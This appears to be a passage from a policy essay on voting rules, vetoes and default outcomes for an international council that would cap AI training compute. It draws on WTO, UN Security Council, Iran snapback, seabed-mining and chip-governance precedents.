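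The objection is strongest when the council refuses a run or lowers the cap, because the outvoted builder then has to obey. When the council approves a run against E's vote, E doesn't have to do anything, so it can't resist by disobeying. Builders can often protect themselves by ignoring a decision, whereas other states depend on the voting rule.

Supporters of a qualified majority can reply that a double majority would secure the consent of most builders before the council tried to bind the rest. The IAEA's founders used a version of this rule for the agency's Statute, which could enter into force only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. None of those five could block the agency alone, and the other states couldn't set it up without them.

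Suppose an AI council has 20 members, five of which host frontier training, and changing the cap on the size of training runs takes 14 votes, including four of the five builders. The 15 other states have the 14 votes, but they can't lower the cap without the support of four builders. The builders need nine of the other states to raise it. No builder can block a change alone, but any two can. If one builder voted against a lower cap and then defied it, the other four would have voted for it, and they could put much more pressure on that builder than the states without AI industries could.

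This works less well with only two builders. In the five-member council, a rule requiring the consent of most builders would need both A and B to agree, so each would have a veto again. If one builder's consent were enough, A and the others could outvote B, and B would have no protection. The United States and China would probably be in this position today.

The second group could instead include states that control the supply of advanced chips, such as C. If a change required votes from two of A, B and C, and four votes overall, neither A nor B could block it alone. A lower cap supported by A, C, D and E would pass over B's objection, and C could stop selling chips to B if B refused to comply. But B might already have enough chips to continue for some time, and it might refuse to join a council that could use the chip supply against it.

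The two tests could also differ for raising and lowering the cap. To raise it, the 20-member council might require 16 votes overall but only three of the five builders, since states without AI companies need protection from a risk they can't avoid. To lower it, the council might require 11 votes overall and four builders, since the builders would have to stop. Two builders could then keep a dangerous cap in place, but outvoting them might not make anyone safer if they were prepared to ignore a lower one.

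## The case for a default outcome that only a collective vote can overturn

A council can also change how easily scale-ups go ahead by deciding what happens when a vote fails. Supporters of this approach think the default matters more than the number of votes required, because states that like the default don't have to persuade anyone. They can vote no, abstain or keep talking until the deadline passes.

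When approval takes four votes in the five-member council, A's training run goes ahead in 6 of the 32 possible combinations of votes. If four votes are needed to stop the run instead, it goes ahead in 26 of them.

| Votes needed to overturn the default | Run goes ahead if the default is refusal | Run goes ahead if the default is approval |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Four | 6 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
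| Five | 1 of 32 | 31 of 32 |

The default matters more as the required number of votes rises. Under a three-of-five rule, the default makes no difference when all five states vote, because one side always has at least three votes. But if one state abstains and the other four split evenly, neither side has three votes, so the default outcome stands.

States can also agree on a default before they know who will later want to block a decision. A government might accept automatic penalties for cheating when it joins, even though it would later veto a penalty against itself. The MIRI draft's default favours the less cautious side, since its emergency limits lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them. Defaults can also work the other way, as they do in trade rules and the sanctions on Iran.

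### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses reverse consensus to settle trade disputes, which means an outcome stands unless all members agree to overturn it. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, normally decide by ordinary consensus, but they use reverse consensus for a few steps. They must set up a panel to hear a complaint, and later adopt its report, unless they decide by consensus not to. The same applies to adopting rulings on appeal and authorizing retaliation against a country that doesn't comply.

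The losing country would need the winner's agreement to reject a ruling, because the winner's objection alone is enough to keep the ruling in place, even if every other member dislikes it.

Before the WTO began in 1995, a country that lost a dispute under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade could block the ruling. *Arrested norm development* recounts a 1988 debate on reforming that system, in which the European Economic Community admitted that it might seem "illogical" for a party to a dispute to have this veto. Reverse consensus removed the veto without introducing majority voting.

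A current dispute shows how the rule works. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to examine extra American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, which blocked the request at the first meeting. If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the members must set up the panel unless they all agree not to, and Brazil can block that agreement by itself.

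Countries can still postpone the automatic result if they would rather negotiate. At the same meeting, China and Türkiye asked for more time before members considered a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and members agreed to wait until 17 December. The United States had supported a postponement in another dispute in April. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) explains that the delay preserved both sides' rights, because reverse consensus would still apply when members considered the report.

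### How the United States stopped the appeals

The WTO's founders left one important step, appointing Appellate Body members, under ordinary consensus. The Dispute Settlement Body makes these appointments, so any country can block one. The Appellate Body hears appeals and should have seven members serving four-year terms, three of whom hear each case.

The first Trump administration blocked replacements for members of the WTO Appellate Body as their terms ended. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse this policy. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since 11 December 2019, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

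The United States weakened reverse consensus without changing the rule itself. Under Article 16.4, the members can't consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is over. A country that loses can therefore block adoption by appealing to a body with no judges, which gives it much the same veto that losing countries had before 1995.

WTO rules require appeals to finish within 90 days but don't specify what happens if the Appellate Body misses that deadline. If the panel's ruling had automatically become final after 90 days, blocking appointments would have made it harder to appeal but would not have protected the losing country from the ruling.

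At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed to begin filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, on behalf of 132 members, almost four-fifths of the total. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. The United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to.

This complaint reflects a real drawback of reverse consensus. A country that thought the judges had misread the law could not stop the members from adopting their ruling. The WTO can issue its own interpretation of a rule with three-quarters of its members' votes, according to Forethought, but such a majority is hard to assemble. Blocking appointments was one of the few ways a single dissatisfied country could put pressure on the judges.

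Some WTO members now use a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between countries that have joined. It does not cover disputes with countries that haven't. WTO members have also discussed making panel reports final, which would remove the need for an appeal.

An AI council might agree that an order to pause a dangerous training run stands unless all members reject it, but require consensus to appoint the inspectors who issue such orders. One member could then prevent any orders by blocking every appointment. To avoid this, inspectors could stay in office until the council chose their successors, and their budget could continue at the previous year's level if members failed to agree on a new one. The council would also need a workable way to correct the inspectors' mistakes, such as a four-fifths vote, so that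 governments had less reason to attack the inspectorate.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council used a similar default in Resolution 2231, adopted on 20 July 2015. The resolution endorsed an agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to do so.

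The resolution avoided this problem with a procedure known as snapback. Its text, as published by the United Nations, sets out the following steps.

1. A country that takes part in the nuclear agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief. If no member proposes this resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
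3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the earlier sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

The vote was on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a permanent member could restore the sanctions with a veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

It was less clear who could start the procedure. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 but tried to invoke snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed its right to do so, and the Council took no action.

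France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the agreement, invoked snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. An ordinary proposal to impose sanctions might have won the same nine votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

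A week later Russia and China proposed extending the agreement's timetable by six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the proposal failed by the same margin. According to the Western governments, the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran do not accept this. Britain told the Council that the resolution required only a participant's notification. Russia replied that the three European governments should first have completed the nuclear agreement's procedure for resolving disputes, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

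Both sides could point to a default in the resolution. The resolution also provided that all its terms would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the nuclear agreement's adoption day, and that the Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China say both things happened. But the resolution cancels that ending if snapback has already taken effect, so the dispute depends on whether the notification was valid, which the resolution gave no court or official the power to decide.

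The sanctions may have returned automatically, but the Council still had to agree on who would monitor them. The committee that supervises them makes decisions by consensus, and its expert panel must also be appointed by consensus. By June 2026 the committee had not approved the eight experts proposed to it, apparently because Russia and China objected, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Those two countries also blocked the committee's reports in March and June. The Council could still meet on the subject in March because adopting the agenda required only nine votes and no member could veto it.

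The dispute over Iran also helped delay the Council's choice of committee leaders for 2026, which it had still not made by August. The ten elected members and five incoming ones called this the longest delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions could return without Russia's or China's consent, but the panel meant to report violations could not continue without it. As at the WTO, the default protected a decision but did not guarantee the people needed to make it effective.

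A snapback clause could help an AI council lower its compute cap quickly. Suppose the council raises the cap from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, on the condition that if any member reports a serious danger, the cap returns to 10^27 after 30 days unless four of the five members vote to keep the higher limit. If one member reported a danger and a second agreed, the other three could not stop the lower cap from returning.

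B might also use the clause just to hold back A. To discourage this, the council could require the inspectors to confirm that a report met a basic standard of evidence, or limit how often each member could file one. It would also need to name someone in advance to decide whether a notification was valid, and make sure the inspections needed for the lower cap began automatically.

### Defaults that favour going ahead

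The International Seabed Authority's voting rules favour companies that want to mine, because opponents must win a vote to block a recommended plan. States and companies submit plans for exploring or exploiting the seabed beyond national waters. A commission of experts reviews each plan and can recommend it by majority vote. Under a 1994 agreement, the Authority's Council must approve a recommended plan unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. If the Council makes no decision, the plan is approved automatically, normally after 60 days.

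The Council has 36 members. If they all vote, rejecting a plan takes at least 24 votes, including a majority in each chamber. Three of the chambers have only four states each, so two states in one of them can block a rejection that the other 34 members support.

If the experts don't recommend a plan, however, its supporters need two-thirds of the votes, and no chamber may have a majority against it. The experts' recommendation therefore determines which side has to build a large coalition.

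Industrialised countries had worried that political opponents would use their votes to refuse qualified mining companies. Under this default, a company that satisfies the experts can be fairly confident of approval. An AI developer might want the same assurance before spending billions of dollars on chips and data centres. But if the experts wrongly endorsed a dangerous training run, two states might be able to stop all the others from rejecting it.

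The 1994 agreement contains another default, which applies when the Authority has not finished its rules on commercial mining. A state can ask the Authority to complete them within two years. If it misses that deadline, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" any pending plan, although states disagree about whether this obliges it to approve. Nauru made this request in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without finished rules. No mining application was pending then, so the Council did not have to settle the question. An AI council that copied this clause might have to consider a frontier run before it had agreed on what evidence of safety to require.

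The EU uses a reverse majority to make fiscal penalties harder to block. Its rules limit the deficits and debts of countries that use the euro. In 2003 the Commission tried to move France and Germany closer to penalties for excessive deficits, but it could not get enough votes in the Council of the EU. Since 2011, a fine the Commission recommends under these rules has taken effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days.

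This gives the Commission more influence over the result, and governments more reason to lobby it. In 2016 Spain and Portugal faced fines for failing to correct their deficits. The voting rule would have helped the Commission impose them, but the Commission recommended setting both fines at zero, and the Council let that recommendation stand.

EU decisions on genetically modified crops also show how a deadlock among states can leave the decision to officials. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) mentions three proposals to authorise modified soybeans and maize. National representatives gave "no opinion", meaning there was no qualified majority for or against, so the proposals went to an appeal committee. If that committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may approve them itself.

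Resolution 2231 also contained a default in favour of approval. A joint commission of the nuclear agreement's participants could recommend allowing certain nuclear-related sales to Iran. Its recommendations took effect unless the Security Council rejected them within five working days, and a permanent member could veto the rejection. The resolution therefore made it easy both to restore sanctions after an alleged violation and to permit sales the participants had already reviewed. An AI council could likewise use different defaults for emergencies and routine approvals.

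### AI chips whose rules expire

A default would be harder to ignore if AI chips enforced it. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes how states could use flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). This proposed technology would put a security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. The processor would make the chip follow agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

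An appendix to the report describes several ways for states to change those rules. In the basic version, the approvers are a small group of major states or blocs. The manufacturer builds each approver's public cryptographic key into the processor, which accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. A bloc of smaller states could share one key, which would give them a collective veto.

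Requiring every signature prevents some states from imposing rules that mainly hurt another state. But then states can add a restriction only if the approver most willing to take risks agrees it is necessary. Aarne and Petrie point out that a larger group will probably include someone with a higher tolerance for risk, and will take longer to agree.

In their design, the rules also expire, perhaps after three months. If a clock in the processor reaches the deadline before the owner has installed new rules, the chip locks down. This forces owners to keep up to date, but it also reverses the effect of a veto. An approver that refuses to sign new rules can shut down everyone's chips when the old rules expire, instead of keeping the old rules in force.

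Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could use this power to hold the whole system hostage and demand concessions. The threat would be especially serious if the approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then disable its rivals' chips and keep using its own.

They therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the old rules when the full group can't agree on new ones. The number of signatures an extension requires determines who can cause a lock-down. With five approvers, the main options would be as follows.

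| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Fewest refusals that cause a lock-down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | Five | One state can secretly keep looser rules in force |
| Three | Three | Three states can make demands of the other two |
| Five | One | Any state can make demands of all the others |

The one-signature option is vulnerable to cheating. Suppose all five approvers sign stricter rules after a dangerous test result. Approver A could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and install it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that the stricter rules existed.

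Chips could guard against this by proving to outsiders which rules they were running and blocking any return to an earlier version. But A could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a protected processor that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie say this needs more research.

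States could instead accept the risk of a lock-down. Aarne and Petrie note that some might welcome a rule under which AI development continues only with every approver's consent, since the consequences could affect all of humanity. A lock-down would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for research and development, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing AI systems while governments debated new ones.

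Expired chips could return to a restrictive baseline instead of locking down. The baseline might permit small computations but prevent large training runs. This would protect ordinary users and make a failed negotiation much less damaging. Aarne and Petrie think it would be technically very difficult to include in early versions of the hardware.

They also consider replacing the approvers with a rule requiring k of n votes. A state that couldn't block a change alone could face rules that targeted it, such as one that slowed down a type of chip used mainly there, or one meant to force it to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But states might accept a k-of-n rule if they feared that one country could become too powerful and didn't know which one.

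The last option is a ratchet that allows rules only to become more permissive. After an AI disaster, for example, states might ban all workloads above a moderate FLOP limit, then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. Owners would have little reason to fear future abuse, because new rules could only give them more freedom. But the council couldn't tighten a rule that proved too loose or force owners to repair a security flaw. It also couldn't lower the original limit if better algorithms made smaller computations dangerous.

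None of these options would control chips made without the processor, and at first almost all the world's AI chips would lack it. A state with a large stock of older chips would lose less in a lock-down than its rivals, so it would have more power to threaten one.

### Stopping or proceeding in the five-member council

Aarne and Petrie's point about the most risk-tolerant approver applies when inaction leaves AI development unrestricted. If inaction stops development, the most cautious state sets the limit instead. The difference can be large. Suppose all five council members agree on the chance that a proposed run will cause a catastrophe, but A would accept a risk of up to 10%, B 5%, C 2%, D 1% and E 0.1%.

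| Votes needed to overturn the default | Highest risk allowed if the default is stopping | Highest risk allowed if the default is proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2% | 2% |
| Four | 1% | 5% |
| Five | 0.1% | 10% |

If A proposes a run with a 3% risk, A and B support it and the other three members oppose it. Under a four-vote rule, the council refuses the run if the default is stopping, because only two members support it. If the default is proceeding, the run goes ahead, because only three oppose it. Under unanimity, the highest risk the council allows is a hundred times greater when the default is proceeding than when it is stopping.

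Stopping by default makes sense for runs above the cap, because the council can approve a run later but may not be able to undo a disaster. It also gives developers a reason to produce convincing evidence that their runs are safe. If runs proceed by default, the member proposing a run can benefit from withholding information until the deadline, because the other members may not vote against a run they don't understand.

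But stopping by default makes false refusals more common, and it rewards states that gain from delay. B could delay A's run by repeatedly questioning the evidence. A council could reduce this problem by setting a date for the vote and publishing each member's reasons. It could also give the evidence to independent experts, and lower the requirement from four votes to three if the experts found the run safe. A would then need votes from two other members instead of three, but it still couldn't proceed just because the council had failed to meet.

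A default of proceeding would work better for routine runs well below the cap. For example, a developer could start one 30 days after reporting it unless the inspectors objected. If these runs were blocked by default, a disagreement over staff or funding could hold up university research that no member considered dangerous. The inspectors would need the power to extend the deadline if a developer gave them incomplete information.

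The council would also have to choose a default for the cap itself. If the cap lapsed each year, A could end all limits by blocking renewal. If large training became illegal when the cap expired, E could threaten to stop the whole industry by doing the same. Keeping the existing cap until members changed it would avoid both threats, but the cap would loosen in effect as algorithms improved. The council could instead schedule a small automatic cut each year and require four votes to cancel it. A and B would then need two of the other three members to keep the limit where it was.

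Any of these defaults would be easier to establish at the start than to add later. Russia and China accepted snapback as part of an agreement they wanted, ten years before the Europeans used it. Similarly, when A joined the council, it might agree to automatic cuts in the cap if B accepted the same cuts. Once A was ahead and the next cut was about to stop one of its training runs, it would have much less reason to agree.

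## Whether vetoes cause paralysis

Critics of vetoes argue that an organisation can't do its job if one member can stop it from acting. Supporters of a veto on AI scale-up can answer that if the council fails to agree, the existing cap stays in force, which may be safer. Which side is right depends on how often members would deadlock and what would happen to AI in the meantime.

### Which caps could survive a vote

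*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the standard account of how vetoes affect change. The winset is the set of all alternatives that enough members would prefer to the status quo. If it is empty, nothing can change. Adding veto players can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. The winset also shrinks as the veto players' views move further apart.

To apply this to the five-member council, suppose for illustration that A prefers a cap on training runs of 10^28 FLOP, B 10^27.5 (about 3 × 10^27), C 10^27, D 10^26 and E 10^25. Each state votes for whichever of two caps is closer to its preference, measured in powers of ten.

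Under unanimity, any cap from 10^25 to 10^28 is stable, because E opposes every increase and A opposes every cut. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four members would lower a cap of 10^28 to 10^27.5 over A's objection, and would raise a cap of 10^25 to 10^26 over E's. Caps from 10^26 to 10^27.5 are stable under this rule, because at least two members oppose any increase and at least two oppose any cut. Under simple majority, only C's preferred cap is stable, because C holds the middle position.

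| Rule | Stable caps (FLOP) | Highest stable cap divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 10^25 to 10^28 | 1,000 |
| Four of five | 10^26 to 10^27.5 | About 30 |
| Three of five | 10^27 | 1 |
| Five to raise, three to lower | 10^25 to 10^27 | 100 |

Unanimity therefore makes the initial cap matter a great deal. If the founders set it at 10^28, A can keep it there even though everyone else considers it too high. Requiring five votes to raise the cap but only three to lower it prevents this, but E can still keep the cap at 10^25 when the other four consider that too low.

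The result also depends on who writes the proposal. Suppose the cap is 10^28 and changing it takes four votes. B will accept anything between 10^27 and 10^28, so if D makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, D can get a cap just above 10^27. If B makes the offer, B can get 10^27.5. If lowering the cap takes only three votes, D needs just C and E, and C would prefer a cap slightly above 10^26 to the existing 10^28. C might later want to return to 10^27, but E could veto the increase.

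Tsebelis also shows that the number of vetoes can matter less than who holds them. A sixth member that preferred 10^26.5 would make no difference to the unanimous council, because A or E already opposes any change it would oppose. A sixth member that preferred 10^24 would extend the stable range down to 10^24. A council of just A and E would therefore be as deadlocked as all five states together. The MIRI draft keeps its council small partly to make changes easier, but the United States and China would be enough to deadlock it if they wanted very different caps.

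A state that votes against everything has an effect similar to that of a stricter voting rule. If E rejected every increase on principle, a four-of-five council could raise the cap only when A, B, C and D all agreed.

All this assumes that states vote only on the cap itself. In the introduction to *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) sets aside cases in which someone accepts a worse policy in return for a payment. Such deals could break a deadlock that the theory treats as permanent.

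### Deadlock as a pause

Tsebelis doesn't assume that change is good. Whether people want rules that protect the status quo or rules that make it easy to replace depends on whether they like it. People go on dying while the Security Council is deadlocked over a war, but if an AI council deadlocks over a request to exceed the cap, the developer has to wait, which many supporters of an asymmetric veto would consider a success.

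But Tsebelis also notes that an outside shock can spoil a status quo that used to work well. For an AI cap, the most predictable shock is better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues for its estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continues for four years, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that would have needed 3^4, or 81, times as much compute at the start. That is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which exceeds even the 10^28 that A wanted.

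The members could prevent this by lowering the cap, but the voting rule determines how soon they would. Suppose each state's preference is about capability, so the raw cap it wants falls to a third of its level every year. If the cap starts at 10^27, C, D and E want a cut as soon as algorithms improve. B joins them after about a year, when the cap permits the equivalent of 10^27.5. A agrees only after 25 months, when it permits the equivalent of 10^28.

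| Votes needed to lower the cap | When cuts begin | Rise in permitted compute, adjusted for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Three | At once | None |
| Four | After about a year | About threefold |
| Five | After about two years | Tenfold |

In this example, unanimity lets the cap drift up to the level the most permissive member prefers, and then stops the drift. The 81-fold rise would happen only if the council made no cuts for four years, which could happen if A changed its mind about the danger after using stronger models or rejected the inspectors' estimate of algorithmic progress. National ratification could also delay a cut. The IMF's 2010 reform was delayed for just over five years, and a delay that long would allow a rise of more than 240-fold.

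Progress can also come in jumps. According to the MIRI researchers, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After a similar discovery, a cap of 10^27 would immediately permit the equivalent of 7.2 × 10^27. That is still below A's preferred level, so A would veto a cut. The MIRI researchers also warn that AI systems able to automate AI research could find better algorithms faster than the historical trend suggests.

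Better algorithms would also make the cap harder to enforce. The MIRI draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fifth of one H100 could do the same work after four years. The council would have to keep lowering the monitoring threshold too. The MIRI researchers say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

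If the compute cap automatically fell by two-thirds a year, a deadlock would hold capability roughly constant instead of letting it rise. But if algorithms improved only twofold a year, the cap after four years would allow the equivalent of a fifth of the original compute. A single cautious member could keep the cuts going by vetoing any change, so the council would do better to adjust the cap using a measurement it had agreed on in advance.

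### When deadlock ends the monitoring

A deadlock preserves the default outcome, which, as Tsebelis points out in a footnote, is usually but not always the status quo.

The UN mission in Western Sahara is a recent example. Morocco annexed most of the territory in 1975, and the UN had kept a mission there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two Security Council votes on 30 October 2026. Russia vetoed a US proposal to end the peacekeeping mission in April 2027, replace it with a political mission and endorse autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Russia then proposed extending the existing mission for a year, but this failed with three votes for, one against and 11 abstentions. The mission's mandate expired the next day.

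Both proposals would have kept peacekeepers in place for at least another six months. Because the mandate had an end date, the mission closed at once when neither was adopted. Gaston warns in *Beyond the Veto* that the UN is losing its ability to monitor the area and calm tensions there while the dispute continues.

Vetoes have ended other monitoring in the same way. In March 2024 Russia vetoed an extension for the experts who reported on sanctions against North Korea, and in September 2026 Russia and China did the same to the experts on Iran. The sanctions remained in both cases. If an AI council's inspectors needed a new mandate every year, one member could end inspections by vetoing the renewal, while the cap stayed in force.

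### The Security Council's record

The Security Council has the best-documented record of vetoes. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) attributes 320 vetoes to particular members up to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | On applications to join the UN | On peace and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 |
| Britain | 0 | 30 | 30 |
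| China | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The vetoes over Iran and Western Sahara later that year bring the total to at least 323. Most of the recent vetoes concern a few conflicts. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 58 draft resolutions defeated by veto between 2000 and September 2025. Nineteen were about the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and another 18 were about Syria. The United States cast most of the vetoes on the Middle East drafts, usually to protect Israel, and Russia vetoed all the Syria drafts.

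The same veto rule can also produce very different amounts of deadlock. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), vetoes defeated only ten drafts in the 1990s, when the permanent members got along relatively well. In 2024 alone, vetoes defeated seven, the most since 1986. The number of permanent members didn't change, so this fits Tsebelis's claim that the distance between veto players matters.

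A divided council can sometimes act. Between 1974 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. Yet the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, and it had already imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, despite British vetoes of other drafts. These were its only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War.

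Counting vetoes gives only a rough measure of paralysis. The count misses proposals that governments abandoned because they expected a veto, and it includes some that they put to a vote mainly to make the other side look bad, as the United States did with the atomic energy reports in 1948. An AI council could get a better measure by recording every request to change the cap, including withdrawn ones.

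### Debates and workarounds

The five permanent members of the Security Council can't easily lose the veto, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five. Other states have instead tried to make vetoes more embarrassing. On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject.

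The rule doesn't require a permanent member to explain its vote, but Security Council Report notes that every member that cast a veto between then and the end of 2025 chose to speak at the resulting meeting. The Assembly held 13 such debates in that period. Gaston's *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* mentions later discussion of a veto concerning the Strait of Hormuz.

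In a debate on Iran on 1 October 2026, China blamed the dispute over sanctions on the United States, which had left the nuclear agreement and attacked Iran. The European Union's representative replied that no state should keep the Security Council from functioning. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) also quotes the General Assembly's president, who said such debates "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council.

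There is little sign that the debates have made vetoes rarer, given how many there were in 2024, though they may have prevented some that we can't observe. A similar rule might be more useful in an AI council, where a state blocking a cut to the cap would have to answer technical evidence in public.

The General Assembly has a stronger procedure for getting around a veto. In June 1950 the Security Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could veto further decisions. On 3 November the Assembly responded by adopting the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including the use of force in some cases, but it can't order states to carry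 them out.

The procedure worked well during the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France vetoed calls for Israel to withdraw from Egypt and then attacked Egypt themselves. The Assembly met in an emergency session and created the UN's first peacekeeping force, and Britain and France withdrew under heavy American pressure. The procedure worked less well after Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine in February 2022. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its troops, but Russia ignored the demand.

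An AI agreement could give a wider assembly of states similar powers when the council deadlocks. But letting the assembly approve larger training runs would remove the protection that a veto gives cautious members. It would be safer to let it recommend lower caps and keep the inspectors at work. Gaston suggests that the General Assembly could similarly use its own authority to preserve some of the Western Sahara mission's work. An assembly's recommendation wouldn't make a country stop a training run, but it could give other states a basis for withholding chips.

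### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is probably the most discouraging precedent for a consensus rule. It has 65 member states, including all those with nuclear weapons, and makes every decision by consensus. It hasn't produced a treaty since the 1990s, and for most of that time its members couldn't even agree on a programme of work.

One of the main disputes is over a proposed ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Members agreed in May 2009 on a programme that included negotiating the ban, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to start. It argued that banning only future production would lock in India's larger stockpile. A country that had fallen behind in AI could object to a cap on training for the same reason, expecting it to preserve a rival's lead.

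During this deadlock, states without their own moratorium have remained free to produce more fissile material. Similarly, a veto would leave AI training unlimited until states agreed on a first cap.

The Conference wasn't always paralysed under this rule. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and had negotiated most of the nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. India then blocked consensus on the test ban, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But India can still block the treaty from entering into force, because it is one of 44 named states that must all ratify it first. The treaty still isn't in force.

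States have also negotiated without those most likely to object. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI agreement without the United States or China would have the same weakness.

### Consensus rules and performance

Evidence from other organisations also suggests that consensus makes action harder. In a survey summarised by Forethought, staff at international organisations rated their organisation's ability to solve problems lower if it made decisions by consensus. But the survey measured opinions, not results, and security organisations, which tend to choose unanimity, may perform worse because their problems are harder.

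Comparing one organisation before and after a change of rule avoids some of this difficulty. Tsebelis cites the Single European Act, which governments signed to create a single European market. Member states were already formally allowed to use qualified majority voting, but an informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, had made unanimity the norm. After the Act took effect in 1987, governments considered hundreds of new laws and completed the single market within five years. The new rule probably helped, but the governments had also agreed that they wanted a single market, so their preferences may have converged at the same time.

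The EU later had trouble reforming its institutions, a step that still required every government's consent. After the 2004 enlargement, 25 governments agreed on a constitutional text, but König and Finke (2007) call its reforms modest, and French and Dutch voters rejected it. An AI council that began with an unworkable voting rule might have the same difficulty changing it.

Some older evidence also suggests that formal rules don't fully determine how organisations make decisions. Forethought cites a 1980 review by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, which found that the most efficient economic organisations used weighted voting but usually reached decisions by consensus. These organisations had narrow tasks, objective criteria and capable staff. An AI council would find consensus harder when the evidence was uncertain.

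### Why the great powers got a veto

Defenders of the Security Council veto say that critics judge it by the wrong standard. The UN's founders wanted to keep the most powerful countries in the organisation and to stop the UN from going to war against one of them. The United States had never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations. The League had let any member of its council block action, so the founders saw a veto for five members as less restrictive.

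The smaller states had little choice but to accept the veto. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the US senator Tom Connally told them that they could defeat it only by destroying the UN Charter, and then tore up a copy. The sponsoring governments argued that the permanent members could not be expected to act on a decision "in which they had not concurred".

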